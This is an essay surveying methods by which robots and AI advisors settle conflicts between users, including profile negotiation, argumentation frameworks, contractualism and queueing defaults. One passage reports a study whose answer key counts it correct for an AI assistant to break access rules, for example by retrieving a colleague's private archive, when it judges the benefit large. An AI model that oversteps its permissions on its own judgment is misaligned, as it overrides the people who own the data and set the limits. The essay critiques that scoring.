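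A second experiment measured how long the robot takes with randomly generated profiles of 10 to 100 dispositions. The smallest cases took about 1.0 second and the largest usually took 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, with a few outliers. Starting the components for the interrupting user takes about a second of this, so the negotiation itself usually takes well under a second, even with 100 dispositions.

Reichert and colleagues conclude that their mechanism is faster than negotiation between two robots. This is true for very large profiles, where RobEthiChor took 11.5 seconds, but it isn't clearly true for realistic ones. RobEthiChor averaged 0.67 seconds with its invented users, less than the mall robot needs to get started, although the two measurements don't cover exactly the same steps. The TurtleBots also ran on small Raspberry Pi computers, while the simulation ran on a laptop with a graphics card.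 Still, it makes sense that a robot with no messages to send would slow down less as the number of offers grows.

Negotiation is slowest in the cases where it is least useful. When every condition is true of both users, their claims are identical and score the same under any profile. A tie counts as a rejection, so the robot goes through all the offers and then applies the default rule.

### Where the answer keys come from

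Both teams report that their systems matched the expected outcome every time. The researchers worked out the expected outcomes by hand from the same user profiles and conditions that the programs used, and for RobEthiChor a second researcher repeated the work independently to catch mistakes. A perfect match shows that the software does what its designers intended. This is useful to check, because a mistake in swapping the roles or adding the conditions could easily have sent the robot to the wrong room. But a program that correctly followed a bad rule would also match expected outcomes based on that rule.

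Testing whether the robot chooses well would require a standard from outside the system. Researchers could ask real people to fill in profiles, show them conflicts like the one in the mall, and ask who should get the robot before revealing what it would do. If people often rejected the result their own grades produced, something would be wrong with the grades or the way the robot adds them up. Neither team has done this yet. Memon and colleagues had no profiles from real users and plan experiments on whether people accept the system. Reichert and colleagues also propose user studies, which they think could reveal mismatches between the priorities people state and how they feel about the robot's decisions.

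The hospital case shows how much this kind of answer key leaves out. According to his biography, Bob believes that elderly people, people with health problems and non-native speakers should have priority, but in a hospital he thinks medical needs and physical impairments should come first. The researchers gave old age a 1 in his hospital profile, though a 2 would have fitted the biography about as well. With a 2, Bob's claim would have tied with Alice's at 14, his robot would have rejected her last offer, and the default rule would have decided who went first. The expected outcome would have changed with the grade, and the software would still have matched it.

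## Fifth view: weighing the users' reasons

Suppose Bob gives elderly people a 4 because he thinks it is painful for them to stand and wait. If there is a bench nearby, his reason no longer applies, and the 4 should count for less. The mall robot can't make this correction, whether it adds the grades or negotiates with them, because Bob's profile contains only the grade and not his reason for it.

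The main argument for comparing reasons instead of totals is that anyone can rebut a reason by showing that it rests on a mistake or doesn't apply, but can counter a grade only by giving a higher one. If a reason fails completely, nobody has to measure how strongly the user held it.

Reasons also make better explanations. If Alice asks why the robot is leaving her, it can answer, "Bob needs his medicine within ten minutes, and you said you could wait." She can accept or dispute those reasons, whereas she would learn very little from "14 to 13." If she never said she could wait, the robot has a specific claim to check.

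### Arguments, attacks and defence

The usual way to program this comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Suppose the robot has three arguments:

- **A:** The bench is roped off for repairs.
- **B:** Bob can wait in comfort, because there is a bench beside him.
- **C:** The robot should help Bob first, because standing is painful for him.

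A attacks B, and B attacks C. Nothing attacks A, so the robot accepts A and rejects B. Because B is rejected, the robot accepts C. A defends C by attacking B, even though A is not about who should go first. If the bench were free, A would be false, and the robot would accept B and reject C.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It is admissible if it also defends its members, so that whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks back. The set {A, C} is admissible, but {C} alone is not, because C does not attack B. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Here {A, C} is the only one, so the verdict is clear.

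The outcome is less clear when two arguments attack each other, such as "Bob first, because he is elderly" and "Alice first, because she is in a hurry". Each defends itself by attacking back, so there are two preferred extensions and no decision. A more cautious method, the grounded extension, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds whatever they defend. Here it accepts neither argument.

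### The Jiminy advisor

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a software component that recommends what a machine should do in a morally sensitive situation. It uses argumentation to settle moral conflicts between the machine's stakeholders, which can include the manufacturer and the law as well as the users.

Stakeholders can't be available for every decision, so each one supplies norms in advance. A regulative norm creates an obligation, such as "a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy". A constitutive norm defines what something counts as. For example, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. A permissive norm makes an exception, such as allowing a professional to break a client's confidence because the client is dangerous. Stakeholders can write these norms without sharing a moral theory, or even having one.

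The advisor combines these norms with the facts to build arguments. Plain facts take priority over arguments about what something counts as, and both take priority over obligations. Permissions also override obligations, since they exist to make exceptions, while two obligations start out with equal priority.

A moral dilemma arises when the sets of arguments the advisor could accept contain conflicting obligations. For instance, one stakeholder's norms might require the machine to call the police, while another's require it to call the parents. Liao and colleagues distinguish this from a disagreement about how to classify a situation, such as whether a conversation was blasphemous. Such a disagreement becomes a dilemma only if it leads to conflicting obligations.

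The advisor begins by working out what each stakeholder's norms require on their own. If there is a dilemma, it has three ways of resolving it, which it can try in this order:

1. **Pool the arguments.** The advisor puts everyone's arguments into one framework and checks which ones survive the others' attacks.
2. **Pool the norms.** It builds new arguments that combine norms from different stakeholders, which no stakeholder could have built alone.
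3. **Rank the stakeholders.** It applies its own rules about whose norms take priority in which circumstances.

Ranking comes last because it openly favours some stakeholders over others.

### A smart speaker that overhears a threat

Liao and colleagues' main example is a smart speaker that has picked up signs of a danger to many lives. The law, the household and the manufacturer have supplied these norms:

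| Stakeholder | Norm |
|---|---|
| Law | A manufacturer's device should comply with the law |
| Law | A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| Household | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy |
| Household | A device that learns of a grave danger to society should report it |
| Manufacturer | A device that detects a possible grave danger should collect data without asking users |
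| Manufacturer | A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there |

The researchers also specify which obligations conflict, and some conflicts run in only one direction. The obligation to protect privacy attacks the obligation to report the danger, but not the reverse. So under the household's norms, privacy wins and the speaker should not report. The law's norms call for the speaker to comply with the law, and the manufacturer's norms call for it to collect data. Each of these three positions conflicts with the other two.

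The pooled arguments have two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the danger, and in the other it protects privacy. Neither includes compliance with the law, because the manufacturer's argument attacks it and the only argument that could defend it, privacy, also conflicts with it.

Pooling the norms makes things worse, because it increases the number of preferred extensions from two to three. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. Together, the two norms form a new argument against the manufacturer's own position. This argument attacks the data collection, which makes compliance with the law defensible again.

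A small change to the norms gives a better result. Suppose that instead of the GDPR norm, the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. Combined with the manufacturer's norm about registration, this permission defeats both the privacy and data collection arguments. The speaker should then comply with the law and report the danger, and the advisor reaches this conclusion without ranking anyone.

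The rules in the original version place the law above the manufacturer whenever a device collects data. They also place the household above the law unless there is a grave danger, in which case the law comes first. Here there is a danger, so the speaker has to comply with the law and the GDPR, and report what it heard.

The obligation to report came from the household, although its norms put privacy first. None of the law's norms mentions reporting. The law's argument defeated the privacy argument, which was the only one against reporting. It defended reporting in the same way that the roped-off bench defended Bob's claim. The speaker can use this chain of arguments to explain its decision to the household.

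If there were no danger, the household's privacy norm would take priority over the norm of obeying the law. This differs sharply from the robot papers, where no user's preference can override hard ethics. Liao and colleagues deliberately chose not to always put the law first. They point out that few people would buy a device that reported every offence its owner committed.

The number of possible extensions can grow exponentially as the advisor adds arguments. The researchers suggest that a self-driving car should use the best recommendation available when time runs out. The ranking can also leave a dilemma unresolved, in which case the machine has to use a default or choose for itself.

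Stakeholders have to identify the sensitive situations in advance, so perhaps they could settle the answers then too. Liao, Pardo and colleagues reply in an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor* that a machine's stakeholders can change during its lifetime. The advisor lets an operator add or remove stakeholders, and shows which stakeholder supported which decision. The evidence for the system so far consists of worked examples and mathematical proofs, with no user trials.

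### Arguments with strengths

In the Jiminy advisor, an attack either defeats an argument or has no effect, but many real objections only weaken an argument. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments can raise and attacking arguments can lower.

To update argument *a*, the robot first adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts the strengths of its attackers. Call the result E, and let b be the starting strength of *a*. Its final strength is then

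b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is above zero,

b − b × E² / (1 + E²) if E is zero or below.

Support moves the strength towards 1 and attack moves it towards 0. If they balance exactly, it stays where it started.

The researchers apply this to a robot that tests older people for frailty, for example by checking their balance. When a test goes wrong, the carer and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it. The possible arguments came from design sessions with health professionals and patients, and from observation. Before the session, the carer and the patient each select the arguments they agree with, and the robot adds arguments based on what it observes during the tests.

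In one example, the carer wants to repeat any failed test, because the robot sometimes measures badly and patients deserve a second chance. The patient doesn't want to, because they are short of time. Every argument and both options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", start at 0.5. For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.6. "Don't repeat" ends at 0.4, so the robot will repeat the test.

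Then the patient loses balance. This observation supports another argument, that the patient may fall, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. Since this argument attacks "repeat", E drops to 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. "Repeat" now has a strength of 0.495 and "don't repeat" has 0.505, so the robot changes its decision.

One advantage of this view is that the robot can respond to a new fact immediately, without retraining. But the result is so close that one more reason from the carer, with a strength of 0.5, would have made the robot repeat the test despite the risk of falling. The formula still relies on totals, now of reasons, so someone can gain an advantage by splitting one reason into three.

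Rebuttals also have little effect. Under this formula, a single attacker can reduce an argument's strength by at most half, even if the attacker has a strength of 1. Civit and colleagues measured the influence of each attack and each support with all the arguments for one scenario active. When the carer rebutted "a family member is waiting" with "the tests won't take extra time", the strength of each option changed by less than 0.005. Arguments that bore directly on the options changed those strengths by 0.11 to 0.15. A user who wants to win therefore gains more by introducing new reasons than by refuting the other side's, which removes much of the benefit of using reasons.

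### Who sets the starting strengths

In another example, the patient wants to repeat failed tests for the sake of accuracy, and the carer doesn't, because too many people are waiting. The carer's reason starts at 0.9 and the patient's at 0.7, so the robot decides not to repeat the tests. Several people then cancel their appointments, the carer lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat them. The new decision is sensible, but the robot reached it only because the carer was willing to lower the number.

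Civit and colleagues also calculated the robot's decision for every possible combination of arguments, with all starting strengths at 0.5:

| Who wants to repeat | Arguments included | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | All (128 combinations) | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Patient | No fall-risk arguments (4) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Carer | All (262,144) | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
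| Carer | No fall-risk arguments (8,192) | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

These figures count every combination equally, so they don't predict what would happen in a clinic. Any one of four warning signs activates the fall-risk argument, so it is active in 15 of every 16 combinations. Real patients may show such signs much less often.

The researchers then varied the starting strength of the fall-risk argument from 0 to 1, in the scenario where the patient wants to repeat the test and the carer doesn't. As the strength rose, the robot repeated the test less often, until it always refused when a risk was present. Whoever sets this number therefore decides how much risk a patient may choose to take. In the earlier example, the robot would have repeated the test even after the patient lost balance if the fall-risk argument had started below 0.375.

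Civit and colleagues leave open who should set the strengths. Users could rate the importance of their own arguments, or a carer's arguments about health could start higher because of the carer's expertise. They warn that the second option could systematically favour carers at the expense of patients' autonomy. They also suggest a safety layer to detect users who manipulate the result, and say the framework still needs testing in real settings. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes a related system whose developers are still investigating realistic scenarios.

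### What nobody could reasonably reject

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add up different people's reasons at all. According to contractualism, people should act in ways that everyone affected could agree to, or that nobody could reasonably reject. The second version is Thomas Scanlon's, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, list three constraints that Scanlon places on objections:

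- An objection must be personal, meaning that it concerns the interests of someone the action affects. "Queueing is a fine tradition" does not qualify.
- It must be individual. It has to rest on the burden to one person, and not on a total across several people.
- It must be generic, so that anyone in the same position could make it. Bob can object that an elderly person would have to stand for a long time, but not that he dislikes Alice.

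The negotiating robot uses Alice's view of how much priority elderly people deserve, but a robot that followed Scanlon would mainly need to find out what Alice and Bob would each have to put up with.

The ban on adding is attractive when the burdens are very unequal. If fifty shoppers want directions and one person urgently needs medicine, the robot should help with the medicine, however many shoppers there are. The ban is harder to accept when the burdens are close. If fifty people will miss their trains and one person will miss a slightly more important train, the robot must help the one person first under a strict reading of the ban.

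### Bargaining, simulating or following a rule

The other version of contractualism, based on what people would agree to, is hard to put into practice because reaching a real agreement takes time, and a robot can't hold a meeting whenever two people want to use it at once. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that a machine should choose between more and less demanding ways of finding an agreement, depending on how much is at stake.

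Actual bargaining, in which the people affected negotiate with each other, takes the most effort. It suits new problems that affect many people, and citizens' assemblies are one example of it. Simulating the bargaining, by modelling each person's interests and working out what they would accept, takes less effort. Following a stored rule, which the researchers regard as the saved result of an earlier bargain, takes the least.

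Because a rule stands in for an agreement, a machine can sometimes detect when the rule shouldn't apply. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and is happy for it to go on. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban, but a machine given this information could recommend an exception.

Levine and colleagues write the choice as a formula. The machine picks the method *m* with the highest expected value of

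Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method produces, and each Δu is one person's gain compared with not cooperating. The Nash product is the product of these gains. C is a penalty for the resources the method uses, including computing and the effort of asking people. Suppose a stored rule has an expected product of 20 and a penalty of 1, while a simulation has 26 and 4. Subtracting the penalties leaves 19 for the rule and 22 for the simulation, so the simulation is better. If the stakes were a tenth as large and the penalties stayed the same, the products would be 2 and 2.6, leaving 1 for the rule and −1.4 for the simulation, so the rule would be better.

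Subtracting the cost makes the result depend on the scale of each user's numbers, a problem the Nash product alone avoids. If Bob merely expressed his gains in numbers ten times as large, the products in the low-stakes case would rise to 20 and 26, and the machine would run the simulation again.

The researchers tested part of the idea on four language models that are now old: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They used 240 stories in which an AI agent could gain something by breaking a rule. In the 120 hard cases, the breach was minor and everyone benefited. In one of these, an AI assistant needs a work email from the private archive of a colleague who can't be reached. Retrieving it would save a $1.2 million bonus pool and secure everyone's job for two years, including the colleague's. In the 120 easy cases, the breach did serious harm for a small gain, such as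 opening confidential genetic data to find a date for a footnote.

Each model answered under four prompts. With no guidance, the models were reasonably accurate and used little computation, but they did less well on the hard cases. When prompted to follow rules, they did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost perfect on both but produced the longest answers. When the models could choose between a rule and a simulation, their answers were in between in length and accuracy, and having the choice seemed to help o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

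A high accuracy score mainly shows that a model followed the bargaining prompt. Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, based on mutual benefit, so the answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. Their bargaining prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other moral ideas, such as rights. They call the experiment an initial illustration and want future tests to cover a wider range of moral trade-offs.

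In a real office, the assistant would also have to guess what Chloe wants, often relying on the account of someone who needs the file and may exaggerate the stakes. Chloe has not actually agreed to anything, and it is disputed whether imagined consent has any authority.

### The secret cigarette

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues' model, from August 2026, builds Scanlon's ban on adding into an argumentation framework. In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell that person's partner. Each person has a weight for how much the information matters to each of two values:

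| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

A weight must reach a threshold, here 2, to count as a reason, so the partner has no privacy reason. The model also restricts who can use which reason. Only the person whose information it is can object on grounds of privacy, and only the person who would receive it can argue that knowing would help them make their own choices. The smoker's 2 for autonomy therefore doesn't count. This leaves the smoker's 3 against telling and the partner's 2 in favour, so the assistant keeps the secret.

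This model handles rebuttals properly. If the smoker had agreed to the disclosure, the privacy argument would fail whatever its weight, and the assistant would tell the partner. The number of people on each side makes no difference. If three other relatives also wanted to know, each with a weight of 2, the smoker's argument, with a weight of 3, would still prevail.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that users could manipulate the result by exaggerating their weights. If the partner raised the 2 to a 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and there would be no verdict. A 4, if the scale allowed it, would let the partner learn the secret. In practice, the researchers expect designers to assign the weights or the system to infer them from context. This would make manipulation harder but give the designers more power. Even with honest users, comparing the smoker's 3 with the partner's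 2 assumes, much as adding scores does, that both mean the same thing by their numbers.

The researchers list other limits. Their model reaches its verdict in one step, without the back-and-forth of real bargaining, and evaluates each action separately from those before and after it. It can't identify a moral concern missing from its list of values, and the computation may be too slow in complicated cases. The most serious limit is that they link winning an argument to passing Scanlon's test only informally. The smoker's 3 is higher than the partner's 2, but this doesn't establish that the partner would be unreasonable to object.

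### Who decides which argument wins

All these systems depend on someone deciding in advance which arguments defeat which others, so a critic could say that they only hide the choice between users inside a more complicated procedure. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), which describes an early version of the Jiminy advisor, has a good example of this. A smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal, and must decide whether to tell the police, only the parents, or nobody. The law's norms require it to call the police. The family's norms favour telling only the parents, and the manufacturer's norms also oppose calling the police.

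The system chooses between the two sides by ranking the values behind them, with legality first, responsibility second and health last. If it compares the most important value on each side, it decides to involve the police, because legality supports doing so. If it compares the least important values, the two sides tie, because both include health. If responsibility ranked above legality, the system would not involve the police under the first method. The researchers assume the original ranking, and in the later paper they also assume the advisor's rules about which stakeholder takes priority.

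The critic is right that a ranking remains, but argumentation can reduce how often a machine needs it. The teenager could argue that the law doesn't apply because the marijuana is medicinal. In the example, the house has observed that it is recreational, so this argument fails on the facts and the machine doesn't have to rank it. The version of the speaker example with the legal permission also needed no ranking of stakeholders, although it relied on the general rule that permissions override obligations.

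The choices that remain are also fairly easy to find and challenge. A household can understand and object to a rule like "the law comes before your privacy when many lives are at risk" more easily than an exponent in a formula. The 2023 advisor also has a safeguard against stakeholders who try to promote themselves. Suppose a manufacturer would gain priority in an emergency and claims that there is one. If another stakeholder has already refuted the claim, the manufacturer can't use that priority to overturn the refutation.

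None of this helps when the users accept the same facts and still disagree. Suppose Bob is elderly and has nowhere to sit, Alice is in a hurry, and both accept these facts. The arguments from her urgency and his age then attack each other, which gives two preferred extensions, and the robot cannot choose between them, just as it couldn't with the grades. Someone still has to decide whether hurry or old age matters more.

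## Which conflicts internal negotiation settles, and which it leaves to a default rule

Negotiation between profiles, like the weighing of reasons, can leave a conflict unsettled, because the robot can make every offer it has and still reach no agreement. The acceptance test is only a subtraction, so we can work out exactly which conflicts end this way. Neither robot team sets out these cases, so the analysis below is derived from their published test, not reported from their experiments.

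The robot gives way on a user's behalf only if that user's own grades score the other person's claim higher than their own. With two users, there are four possibilities. Suppose Alice has the robot, Bob interrupts, and each has one condition to disclose:

| Alice's grades favour | Bob's grades favour | Negotiation | Who gets the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | agreement | Alice |
| Bob | Bob | agreement | Bob |
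| Alice | Bob | no agreement, so first come, first served | Alice |
| Bob | Alice | agreement on the first offer | Bob |

When both profiles favour the same person, that person wins, however many conditions each user has. If Alice is ahead by both sets of grades, her side won't accept even Bob's full claim, and his side will eventually accept the offers made for her. This assumes that no condition counts against its owner and that nobody withholds a condition they need.

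When each profile favours its owner, negotiation deadlocks and the robot applies the default rule. The robot does reach an agreement when each profile favours the other person, but it could equally well have reached the opposite one.

An agreement rate therefore means little on its own. If each profile is equally likely to favour either person, independently of the other profile, each row of the table comes up a quarter of the time and three-quarters of conflicts end in agreement. RobEthiChor's invented users also agreed in about three-quarters of runs, which is no better than chance. Their grades weren't random, but the rates don't show that negotiation found much common ground between them.

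Ties cause a further problem, because the test requires a score strictly above zero. Suppose the two claims tie under Alice's grades, and Bob's grades favour Bob. Nobody's grades favour Alice, yet she doesn't give way, so the negotiation fails and she keeps the robot because she came first. Designers could fix this by letting an indifferent user give way to one who isn't.

### Whose grades matter

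In the table, Bob gets the robot exactly when Alice's grades favour him, whatever his own grades are. This holds whenever the person interrupting has only one condition and the default is first come, first served, as in the original mall example. There, Alice's grades put her ahead 7 to 2, so the robot would take her to the bathroom even if Bob filled in his profile at random. Either his side accepts her offer, or the negotiation fails and she keeps the robot by default.

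Bob's profile affects what the robot can tell him. If his grades favour Alice, it can explain that by his own standards she should go first. If they don't, it can only say that she was there before him. The explanation may matter to him, but it gives him much less influence than the word "negotiation" suggests.

Autili and colleagues want conflict-resolution methods to avoid unduly favouring any stakeholder's values when no predefined rule settles the matter. The mall robot treats the two users symmetrically while it exchanges offers, but the default then favours whoever already has the robot. This is less of a problem for two robots waiting for an elevator, since the robot that arrived first doesn't necessarily receive the first offer.

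### When each would let the other go first

When two users each grade the other's claim above their own, the robot serves whichever of them interrupts. Suppose Alice has a small child, and grades small children 2 and elderly people 5. Bob is elderly, and grades small children 5 and elderly people 2. If Bob interrupts while the robot is serving Alice, the robot uses her grades and leaves her to serve him, because his age scores 5 and her child scores 2. If Alice interrupts Bob, the robot uses his grades, which give her child the higher score, and leaves him to serve her.

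Alice and Bob could keep interrupting each other for some time. After the robot leaves Alice for Bob, she can ask for it again. The robot then turns back because she is now the one interrupting, and Bob can do the same to her. The robot deletes the loser's data after each negotiation, so unless it keeps some other record, it would treat each request as new. Autili and colleagues list stable behaviour and guaranteed convergence among the unsolved engineering problems in ethical negotiation. In this case, each negotiation converges, but the robot may never reach either the bathroom or the pharmacy.

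In the tests by Reichert and colleagues and by Memon and colleagues, the order never affected the result. This is consistent with the example, but it means that no pair of invented users was in quite the position the example describes. The published profiles suggest one reason. At the airport, the pregnant Alice gives pregnant people a 4 and Bob gives them a 3, while the elderly Bob gives elderly people a 4 and Alice gives them a 3. Users who rate needs like their own more highly than others do will tend to deadlock more often than they defer to each other.

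In a deadlock, the robot is assigned first come, first served, so the finding that order never mattered must refer to the result of the negotiation, and not always to who gets the robot.

Reichert and colleagues suggest that when the active user is less willing to be interrupted, the other person should start with a small disadvantage. This would also help with mutual deference, although they propose it for a different reason. For example, the robot might leave Alice only if her grades favoured Bob by more than one point. If each user favours the other by 3 to 2, the interruption would then fail. The robot would still turn back in the 5 to 2 example, so designers would also need to limit how often the same people can reopen the question.

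### The order in which facts come out

With more conditions, the outcome of mutual deference depends on how many conditions the robot must disclose for Alice before Bob's side accepts, and how many for Bob before Alice's side accepts. The person who needs fewer disclosures wins. If the numbers are equal, the person who makes the first offer wins.

The order of disclosure can therefore change the result. Suppose Alice has a small child and is in a hurry, while Bob is elderly and has a health condition. These are their grades:

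| Give precedence to | Alice's grade | Bob's grade |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 2 | 4 |
| people in urgency | 1 | 1 |
| elderly people | 4 | 1 |
| people with health conditions | 1 | 2 |

Each person's profile favours the other by 5 to 3. Bob interrupts, and the robot discloses his health condition first, because he grades it higher than his age. The condition scores only 1 by Alice's grades, against her 3, so her side rejects it. The robot then discloses her child, which scores 4 by Bob's grades, against his 3, and his side accepts. Alice keeps the robot. If the robot had disclosed Bob's age first, his age would have scored 4 by Alice's grades, and Bob would have won immediately.

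The robot starts with the fact its own user considers most important, which may not be the one that would persuade the other side. When only one user would give way, this choice normally affects only how long the talks last and how much the robot discloses. It would also affect the result if the robot stopped too soon.

Suppose Alice interrupts Bob, and the grades are the same as in the original mall example, except that Alice now grades urgency above small children. The robot first discloses that she is in a hurry. By Bob's grades, her hurry scores 3 and his age scores 4, so his side rejects that reason. If the negotiation ended there, Bob would keep the robot, even though Alice's full claim scores 8 by his grades.

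RobEthiChor's published rule and pseudocode prevent this, because the talks continue until both sides run out of conditions. Bob's robot rejects Alice's first offer and makes its only offer, that he is elderly, which her robot rejects. Her robot then adds the child, and his accepts.

Someone adapting the method for a single robot could easily lose this safeguard. Reichert and colleagues write that their engine stops when there is an agreement or "no offers remain". A programmer who took that to mean that one side had run out would end the talks after Bob's only offer, and the child would never come up. All their test results matched the expected ones, so an early stop probably never changed a result. Their replication package is public, and a test with exactly these grades would show whether the code handles the case properly.

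### First come, first served as the default

The default rule decides every deadlock, so users need some reason to accept it. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, argue that waiting longer doesn't in itself give anyone a stronger claim. In one of their examples, a government is still deciding who should get its scarce supply of the flu drug Tamiflu when frightened people start queueing outside the building where it will be handed out. John and Millum doubt that this obliges the government to give those people any priority.

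John and Millum think it is usually wrong to push into an existing queue. Suppose your shopping will take five minutes at the checkout, and the person behind you needs only one. If she goes first, she finishes five minutes sooner and you finish one minute later. Most people would still be outraged if she pushed in, but nobody minds if she uses an express checkout, which also lets her finish before someone who arrived earlier. John and Millum explain the difference by a duty of fairness. People who hold back to follow a reasonably just system are entitled to expect the same from others, and the express checkout is part of the system.

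A robot that allows interruptions could be like the express checkout, provided users know the procedure. Alice would then have little basis for saying that Bob had pushed in. If the mall had told her that the robot serves people strictly in order, she would have a real complaint.

John and Millum also argue that, in a system designed from scratch, serving people in order of arrival is fairly efficient when their circumstances are relevantly similar, and comes close to the fairness of a lottery if anyone was equally likely to arrive first. This argument fits two healthy shoppers who both want directions better than it fits a deadlock between Alice and Bob. One of them is in a hurry, the other is elderly, and they disagree about which difference matters. The robot treats them as equals only because it has no agreed way to rank them.

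Even so, the rule has a practical advantage over tossing a coin, which would make the robot abandon Alice partway through her errand in half of all deadlocks. The case for keeping the queue is weaker when the robot hasn't started either errand.

Another possible default is to serve the person for whom waiting is most costly. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, use a model by Allon and Hanany to work out when self-interested people would accept this. In a single encounter, nobody selfish would let a stranger go ahead. But people who keep returning to the queue may accept the practice, because they will sometimes be the one in a hurry. The condition is

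δ / (1 − δ) ≥ c_L / (c_H − c_L) × 1 / (α(1 − α))

Here δ is how much people care about future visits compared with the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The burden of waiting is c_H for a hurried person and c_L for everyone else, and α is the share of people who are hurried. If waiting burdens a hurried person five times as much and half of all people are hurried, δ has to be at least 0.5. If only one person in ten is hurried, δ has to be at least 0.74, because each person waits longer for their turn to benefit.

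White and colleagues tested whether this helps explain what people find acceptable. They showed American adults cartoons of children queueing for a snack, in which one child had a reason to go to the front, such as needing a napkin. Their model combined the condition above with whether the child would get a snack without having waited for it. Its predictions correlated above 0.9 with the average judgements in one study with 48 usable participants and another with 200. The researchers fitted the model to these same judgements, so the correlation probably overstates how well it would predict new ones, and the results may not apply to more serious cases such as medical emergencies.

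The argument gives a mall with regular customers some reason to make "urgency first" its default. It is much weaker for priority based on old age or disability. Alice may be in a hurry next week when Bob isn't, but she won't be elderly for decades. A selfish young person would expect to give way many times before getting anything back, so priority for elderly people needs a moral argument and can't rest on taking turns.

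### Three users can go round in a circle

All the tests by both robot teams involved pairs. Memon and colleagues plan to extend their system to larger groups. Reichert and colleagues suggest running several two-person negotiations and combining the results, but leave open how to combine them. Suppose Alice has a small child, Bob is elderly, and a third user, Carol, is disabled:

| Give precedence to | Alice's grade | Bob's grade | Carol's grade |
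|---|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| elderly people | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| disabled people | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Alice gives Bob a 5 and herself a 3, and Bob gives himself a 3 and Alice a 2, so they agree that Bob goes before Alice. By the same reasoning, Carol goes before Bob, and Alice goes before Carol. Each pair agrees, but the three agreements form a cycle, so the robot has no one to start with.

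If the robot compares two people and then compares the winner with the third, whoever is compared last wins. If it serves people as they interrupt, it leaves Alice for Bob and Bob for Carol, and when Alice asks again, it leaves Carol for Alice. Adding the grades doesn't help either, because each claim totals 10. The product and maximin rules also produce three-way ties.

Voting theorists have been trying to resolve cycles like this one since the Marquis de Condorcet wrote about them in 1785, according to *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025). His cycles came from majority votes, whereas Carol has no say when the robot compares Alice with Bob. Letting all three vote on each pair wouldn't help here, because it produces the same cycle, with every result 2 to 1.

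*An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) describes a rule that disregards the victory with the smallest margin in each cycle. This always leaves at least one option undefeated. If it leaves several, other methods (Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and River) choose among them.

These methods are more useful for elections than for three people in a mall. With three voters and no ties in their rankings, every victory in a cycle of three options must be 2 to 1. If one were unanimous, at least one voter would belong to both of the other majorities, and that voter's own ranking would be circular. All the margins are therefore equal, and *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) accepts that such a perfect cycle must end in a tie.

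The robot could instead measure each victory by how strongly, in points, the loser's grades favour the winner. In the table, all three margins are 2 points. If Alice graded elderly people 4 instead of 5, Bob's victory over her would shrink to 1 point. The robot could then ignore that victory and choose Alice, whom nobody else defeats. But this treats 1 point on Alice's scale as less than 2 points on Bob's or Carol's, and negotiation was attractive partly because it avoided comparing different people's numbers.

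Full circles are probably rare. If all three users were equally likely to rank the claims in any order, with no ties, they would form a circle of clear agreements about once in 108 cases. More often, there is no outright winner, meaning a user who gives way to nobody and to whom everyone else gives way. On the same assumption, there is an outright winner in half of all pairs, a quarter of groups of three and an eighth of groups of four. People who share a culture will agree more often, but each additional user still makes an outright winner less likely.

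Reichert and colleagues raise a related case, in which several people who interrupt agree on who should go first but the active user disagrees with all of them. Suppose Bob and Carol both favour Carol, while Alice, the active user, favours herself. Carol wins her negotiation with Bob but deadlocks with Alice, who keeps the robot because she was there first. A vote would have given Carol the robot by 2 to 1. Combining two-person negotiations this way gives the active user a veto, no matter how many people oppose it.

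### What outside help adds

The best way to resolve a deadlock is often to add another robot, so that Alice and Bob can keep their beliefs about old age and urgency without having to agree. Memon and colleagues suggest similar solutions for when negotiation fails: the losing robot can wait, use another elevator nearby, or plan a route that doesn't need one.

The machine can carry out some of these solutions without outside help. A planner that looked for shared routes before negotiating would avoid some deadlocks, such as when the pharmacy is on the way to the bathroom.

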